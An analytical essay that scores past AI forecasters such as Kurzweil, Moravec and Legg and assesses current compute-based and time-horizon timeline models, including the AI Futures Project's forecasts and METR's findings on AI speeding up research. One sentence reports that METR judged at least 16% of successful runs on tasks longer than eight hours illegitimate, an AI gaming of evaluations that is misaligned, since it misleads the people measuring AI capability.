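Kurzweil made so many dated predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that several people have tried to score them. His own scores are by far the highest. John Rennie reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* that Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 and judged 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil later reviewed 147 predictions for the same year. He told Fortune in 2017 that 86% of them were correct and 78% were correct to the exact year.

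Stuart Armstrong, who had studied the collection of AI predictions with Kaj Sotala, wanted other judges. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the same material into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate each one on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people answered his appeal, and a separate group volunteered through a website called Youtopia.

| Judge | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
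|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 147 | 86% | Not comparable |
| Armstrong, random sample | 10 | 50% | 40% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |

Even the number of predictions depended on how each assessor split Kurzweil's statements. He had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave Kurzweil credit for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same. Splitting can also hurt him. If three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, a strict judge counts four errors where Kurzweil might count one.

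The judges also read everyday words differently. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and maintained that they were. IEEE Spectrum cites a 2008 market survey that expected them to make up only about 6% of the semiconductor market outside memory chips by 2015. In 2005 he said that computers would disappear by 2010. That was false if taken literally, and if he meant that phones and other small devices would take over some of their work, it was already happening.

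Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He thought even 30% accuracy was much better than chance, because the predictions were specific rather than simple yes-or-no guesses. Readers asked what the chance rate was, and nobody could calculate it. Some of the predictions were also less original than they look now. In 1987, the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals for everyday tasks. Admirers often praise Kurzweil for predicting in 1990 that people would use networked computers this way.

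Kurzweil did worse over a longer period. When 34 volunteers graded 105 of his predictions for 2019, they rated about a quarter true or weakly true and about half plainly false. Another grader checked a list of his predictions on Wikipedia and put his accuracy at 7%. A stricter grader than Armstrong, who required every part of a prediction to be right, gave him 10% to 20%.

None of these scores is much evidence about 2029. Many of the predictions depend on the same trend in computing power, so they tend to succeed or fail together. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that someone could make a thousand predictions about computer speed in a thousand minutes, and either nearly all of them would be right or nearly all would be wrong. Another thought Kurzweil had exaggerated how much hardware and biology would change but had done much better on software. That is mildly encouraging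 for a forecast about AI, although some of the software he predicted, such as phone translation that works in ordinary conversation, arrived roughly ten years late.

### The failures that few people collect

Critics choose their examples too. In October 2026, AGIRecord's *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* listed 34 predictions, all about what AI would achieve or bring about. The dates of 20 had passed, and the archive marked all 20 as wrong. The list can't measure how often such predictions fail, because it would leave out any that came true. It also lists Moravec's 1988 forecast under 2010, though his book gave that date for a supercomputer and about 2028 for AI.

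Most of the expired predictions in the archive didn't come from trends in computing power. Herbert Simon, for example, expected human-level machines by 1985, and Marvin Minsky expected them by 1978. Both made these predictions while the field relied on hand-written rules. If anything, their failures count against forecasting from confidence in the methods of the day. Loosemore's median of 2020 is similar, since he hoped to build AGI by imitating the design of the human mind. People regularly cite Moravec's misses as a reason to distrust forecasts based on hardware, but they rarely cite Loosemore's miss against forecasts based on psychology.

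Predictions that AI would not arrive can fail too, but few people keep lists of them. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, eminent researchers routinely said between 2014 and 2016 that brute force couldn't work, and hardly any of them later admitted to being wrong. Many gave no date or number, so nobody can score their predictions. Korb did give dates, and if AGI arrives in 2030, his median will be 170 years too late, a bigger miss than any in AGIRecord's archive.

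A fair count would also credit sceptics who were right. In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray joked that if the optimistic estimates of the brain's computing power were correct, supercomputers should be nearing human intelligence "any day now". He wrote that their software was not on track to pass the Turing test within a decade, and he was right. Branwen objects that the owners of supercomputers wouldn't lend them to AI researchers for years of experiments, but this explains why Gray was right rather than showing that he was wrong.

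The best remedy is to score everyone on the same questions over the same period. Todd did this for eighteen months of recent progress and included himself. When he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, readers accused him of believing company hype. His projections for the end of 2026 were too slow. Eighteen months is short, and a period of fast progress makes optimists look good, but he didn't choose the forecasters by their results.

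### Evidence that is harder to cherry-pick

If a forecaster also predicted what would happen along the way, we have more to check and don't have to wait for AGI. Moravec's record on these earlier predictions is mixed. In his 1998 preface, he predicted factory vehicles that could find their way through unmapped areas by about 2000, small home vacuum robots by 2005 and multipurpose robots by 2010. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, but the early ones mostly bumped their way around a room, and the multipurpose robots never came. He had also sensibly warned that his schedule was "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run", which gave him an excuse in advance for his early misses.

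He did better on AI research in general. He expected it to speed up once ordinary researchers could afford enough computing power, and he expected the machines of the 2010s to fall somewhere between a lizard and a mouse. AlexNet, which set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each.

Legg made fewer predictions of this kind, but they were better. At the end of 2011 he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By 2019 separate systems had learned each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them. Gato, built by Legg's own company, DeepMind, came close in 2022, more than two years late and without hearing. Some of his success therefore came from making his own forecast come true. According to an interview on the fan wiki, he also predicted an AI boom around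 2020, but we can't be sure how far ahead because we don't have a date for the interview.

Reasons given in advance are also difficult to cherry-pick afterwards, because they can be wrong even when the date is right. Moravec's reasons hold up best. He argued that AI had stalled for decades because researchers had weak computers, and that supercomputers would be used for work such as physics simulations. Branwen checked in 2020 and found that nearly all the deep learning research on Summit, then one of the world's fastest machines, was in materials science and biology. Kurzweil expected developers to get their software by copying the brain, but they didn't. Legg's best reasons come from an account he gave years after his forecast.

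Decisions show what a forecaster believed before anyone knew the outcome. Legg was a software engineer when he made his prediction, and it persuaded him to return to university, where he began a doctorate in AI in 2003. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two highly respected AI researchers, had thought he was "pretty crazy" until they changed their minds in 2023. Somebody could have picked him out from his career long before his date looked likely, but his career doesn't prove that his reasoning was good. Moravec was also planning a business around his robot forecasts in 1998, though that tests his predictions about robots more than his date for human-level AI.

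Kurzweil bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that an AI would be able to pass as human by 2029. The bet covers only a narrower version of his forecast, but it will be even easier to judge. It is on public record and has an opponent, so Kurzweil won't be the only one grading it.

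## How far should today's compute-based timeline models be trusted?

Today's models avoid two faults in Cotra's report, because most treat growth rates as uncertain and several make predictions that people can check within a year. But their dates still depend on guesses about how capable AI has to become, and the date predicted by the best-known forecast moved at least a year earlier between August and November 2026. The models are more useful for comparing policies, and for showing when progress differs from what was expected, than for predicting the year AI will reach that level.

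### Replacing the brain with a trend

In Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of Cotra's model, effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do, and each research task that AI takes over speeds up further progress. The model's median forecast was 2043, or about 2030 with Crox's corrections.

Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), also models the economy. One part turns investment into effective compute, another uses that compute to automate tasks, and the resulting growth pays for more investment. Energy shortages, the difficulty of investing quickly and tasks that remain slow all limit growth. GATE is a tool for running scenarios with the user's own assumptions, so it has no official median forecast to score.

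Both models require an estimate of how much compute full automation takes. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo replaced Cotra's anchors with his own direct estimate. He now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that makes such estimates more systematically. Its forecasters choose something observable that rises with effective compute, guess what level it will have reached when AI passes a milestone, and work out how much effective compute that level implies.

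Revenue is the simplest example. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. If the company reaches the milestone at ten times today's revenue, it is about a year away, and at a hundred times, about two. A tenfold error in guessing the revenue at the milestone therefore moves the date by only about a year.

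The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They estimate its date from revenue, from METR's task time horizons and from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They give uplift the most weight. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so their simplified rule assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

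**months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))**

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one of his inputs at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
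|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 | September 2028 |

The figure of 1.04 is the low end of the range in a METR study. METR thought the study understated the effect because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 is the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgment between the two.

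He was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, so the agreement may partly reflect one person's expectations. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members could have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Elsewhere it describes the largest difference between Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's views, beyond the model's explicit inputs, as "a pure vibes-level difference".

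### Extending the time horizon

Extrapolations of METR's time horizon use no compute figures, though they assume that whatever has driven the trend, including compute, will keep growing. The rule has the same form:

**days to wait = doubling time × log₂(target length / current length)**

In January, METR (2026) revised the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, after changing its set of tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later estimate of 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158). It also gives a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

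The time horizon AI would need to start seriously improving itself is a guess. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures team put it at between a few weeks and a few months. Counting from Opus 4.6, the trend reaches three weeks of work (120 hours) in April 2027, three months (500 hours) at the end of 2027, and a year in September 2028. Using the ends of the confidence interval, the one-year date could fall between March 2028 and April 2029.

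*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, put growth at tenfold a year and gave a median of about three years until AGI. It also predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute.

The horizon has also become harder to measure. Most of the tasks behind the original trend took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR needed much longer ones. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of those runs illegitimate. In October, METR's data still had no horizon for several leading models, including GPT-5.5.

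The choice of tasks matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a horizon of years to decades on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicted a horizon of hours or days. A year of work is 250 working days, so going from a one-day horizon to a one-year horizon takes eight doublings, and the choice of measure can move a date by almost three years.

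### Does the curve bend upwards?

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. When it came out, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were later. The timelines forecast behind the scenario depended heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon was assumed to take as long as the last or 10% less time.

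In June 2025, the physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the second version for assuming, with very little evidence, that each doubling of AI's capability takes less time than the one before. Titotal objected that this assumption largely determined the forecast, which hardly depended on what AI could currently do. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 33 months, twenty take 44, and all the doublings that could ever happen fit into 50. Making AI a thousand times less capable at the start adds ten doublings, but going from ten to twenty delays the result by only 11 months. With a constant doubling time of five months, the delay would be 50 months.

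Lifland and Kokotajlo discussed the critique with titotal and corrected parts of the model. They defended the upward bend by arguing that an AI able to do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of its tasks, so the horizon has to rise steeply at some point. This is a good reason to expect a bend eventually, but the forecast date depends on when the bend starts, which the argument doesn't show. Lifland had already distrusted the model, which predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028. His own median was 2030, which he now thinks was closer to the truth.

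The AI Futures Model, which the group published at the end of 2025, has the same problem. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one of that model's 33 parameters, the one that controls the bend, can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper's own model has only eight parameters and leaves out time horizons. Lifland and colleagues later cited the disagreement over the bend as one reason to look beyond time horizons. With uplift, no single change in the table above moves the date by more than two years.

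### How the dates moved

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | Median 2031 |
| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI | Median 2033 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AGI | Median 2035 |
| Spring 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
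| November 2026 | Whole group | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Whole group | AGI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved four years later over nine months, then several years earlier over the next ten months. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A superhuman AI researcher is one that would let a company dismiss all its human researchers without losing anything. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports Kokotajlo's change in forecast in the spring, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November forecasts.

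The largest cause of the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

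Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given that speedup less than a 4% chance. When they kept only the simulations that matched this speedup, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

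This relies heavily on one uncertain measurement. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4-fold when it included models from other companies. If the true acceleration is 1.4-fold and AI still accounts for 80% of it, AI is speeding up progress only about 1.3-fold. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result.

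Keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7 estimate treats that estimate as certain. If METR's method would produce such an estimate 80% of the time when the speed-up is real and 15% of the time when it isn't, the chance that the speed-up is real rises from the model's 4% to only 18%. That is probably too low, because the forecasters also had good reasons to doubt their model. But a surprise this large should have made them doubt the measurement as well as the model.

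Cotra (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

### The case for longer timelines

Ege Erdil, who worked on GATE and later co-founded the company Mechanize, argued in 2025 that AI would not be able to do all remote work until about 2045. He thought AI still lacked many abilities that ordinary jobs require, and that each would take much more compute to develop. He also argued that automating researchers would help less than people expected, because research also needs experiments, which require chips, and that spending on compute could not keep growing at its recent pace for long.

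Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, noted that METR had ruled out training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, but not the compute that the company uses for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

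Tadepalli also doubted the staff's own reports. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees had put the speed-up from AI as high as 12-fold. Tadepalli calculated that with even a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic should be more willing to lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. That figure fits a rule in which research speed rises with the square root of headcount, so that 2% of the researchers would work at about a seventh of the full group's speed. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to keep frontier AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold, which in Greenblatt's model accelerates overall progress by 10% to 12%.

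The comparison is inexact because OpenAI's researchers compared new AI with older AI rather than with no AI, and they work at a different company. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. But the two ways of asking produce such different answers that uplift can't yet count as a measured input.

His other main objection is that evidence about AI research doesn't show how quickly AI will master everything else. In the AI Futures Model, a superhuman AI researcher soon produces AI that outperforms experts in every field. People with longer timelines dispute this step, because many fields have little data and no quick way to check results. METR's assessment isn't evidence either way, since METR mostly looked at tasks with clear answers.

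Lifland and colleagues can reply that their forecast doesn't need the acceleration to continue. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's recent progress in research judgment, with no further speed-up from automation, still gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Both points support an early date for automated research much better than an early date for AGI.

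### What if compute growth halves after 2028?

Money will probably be the first limit on compute growth. If the largest training budget keeps growing 2.5-fold a year from the roughly $400 million that GPT-4.5 cost, it will reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of United States output, about $300 billion, in 2032. After that, compute could grow only about as fast as chips improve, which is 1.35-fold to 1.6-fold a year.

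Power and chip supply could become obstacles at about the same time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that they would allow training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. At 3.6-fold growth a year from GPT-4.5's 10^26, the largest run would reach that size in 2031. The AI Futures Project says that growth in both compute and human labour slows in its model the further ahead it projects, which lengthens the later part of its forecasts.

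The simplest model to test is Cotra's framework with the corrected growth rates, in which physical compute grows 3.6-fold and algorithms improve threefold each year. The table assumes that growth in physical compute, measured in orders of magnitude, halves at the start of 2028, which reduces it to 1.9-fold a year. The last column assumes that algorithmic progress also halves, because researchers can run fewer experiments and have less scale to exploit.

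| Distance from GPT-3 to AGI | No slowdown | Compute growth halves | Progress in methods halves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 orders of magnitude | 2032 | 2033 | 2035 |
| 15 (Cotra's long-horizon anchor) | 2035 | 2037 | 2041 |
| 18 (her evolution anchor) | 2037 | 2041 | 2047 |

In the first row, effective compute has already grown by more than eight orders of magnitude by 2028, so slower growth in chips delays AGI by only about a year. The delay is much longer if AGI needs more compute or if better methods depend on having more compute. Limits on compute therefore don't matter much to a forecaster who expects AGI in the early 2030s. They matter more to one who thinks AGI needs as much compute as evolution used, because nobody knows whether methods would keep improving without more chips. The slowdown would come too late to affect the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027.

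### Predictions already due

*AI 2027* contains many checkable predictions, which makes it easier to grade than Cotra's report was at the same age. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that essentially everything predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. These were the easiest predictions to get right because they covered only the first few months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers with events and found progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75%, and in August the group put it at 70% to 90%. The later scores aren't fully comparable with the first because the group had removed some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power.

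Individual predictions also differed widely from the average. Revenue at the leading AI company eventually exceeded the prediction. The speed-up of AI research was far behind schedule in the first grading, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, but the group found no sign of this. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. If both gradings are right, the measure that had lagged most moved ahead of schedule within a few months, but it is at least as likely that nobody can measure it well.

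Extrapolating time horizons has done better. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in late 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, says the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. At the 131-day doubling time that METR published in January, the horizon would be about 36 hours by now, close to the working week that the best models reportedly manage. After a month, the staff member felt that their own forecasts for the year were "much too conservative".

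### Applying the record as a checklist

Cotra's forecast failed because she gave single values for uncertain rates, spent little time on the input that turned out to matter most, and predicted few things that anyone could check soon. The table shows whether the current methods share these faults. It leaves out GATE, which has no forecast to score.

| Method | Main guess | Uncertain rates given as ranges? | Largest shift from one input | Predictions due so far |
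|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model | Compute needed for full automation | Yes | About eight years | Algorithmic progress much too slow |
| AI Futures Model, using time horizons | How the curve bends | Yes | About 20 years | Earlier version ran somewhat fast |
| AI Futures Model, using uplift | Uplift today and uplift needed | Yes | About two years | Gave under 4% to the speed-up METR later estimated |
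| Time horizon extrapolation | Length and type of task that counts | Doubling time only | Almost three years | January 2026 trend close |

The time horizon does best on this list, but it forecasts the least. We can use it to estimate when AI will probably finish a month-long programming task, but turning that into a date for AGI takes a further guess. The uplift version is less sensitive than the older one to any single input, but its date shifts little partly because it assumes that uplift will keep doubling every few months. If that trend stalls, the date could move by much more than two years.

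Ranges help only if they are wide enough. Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures forecasters, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Three months later, a surprise pointed towards an earlier date instead. Widening the range was still sensible, because it can allow for surprises in both directions.

The group also made its forecasts harder to grade in August, when it decided that all of them assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is reasonable for a forecaster who wants to advise governments on slowing AI down. But if 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, people will argue over whether the forecast was wrong or somebody slowed progress. Anthropic has already delayed a training run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates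 that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, so the delay would do little to explain a missed forecast.

The models are probably best used to estimate how much a policy would delay AI milestones, because a mistake about the starting date affects the runs with and without the policy and so partly cancels out. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Lifland calculates that such a rule would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AGI by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model and found a delay of about four months for superintelligence. Because both analyses used the same model, their agreement shows that outsiders can reproduce its results, but it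 doesn't show that the model's account of how AI speeds up research is correct.
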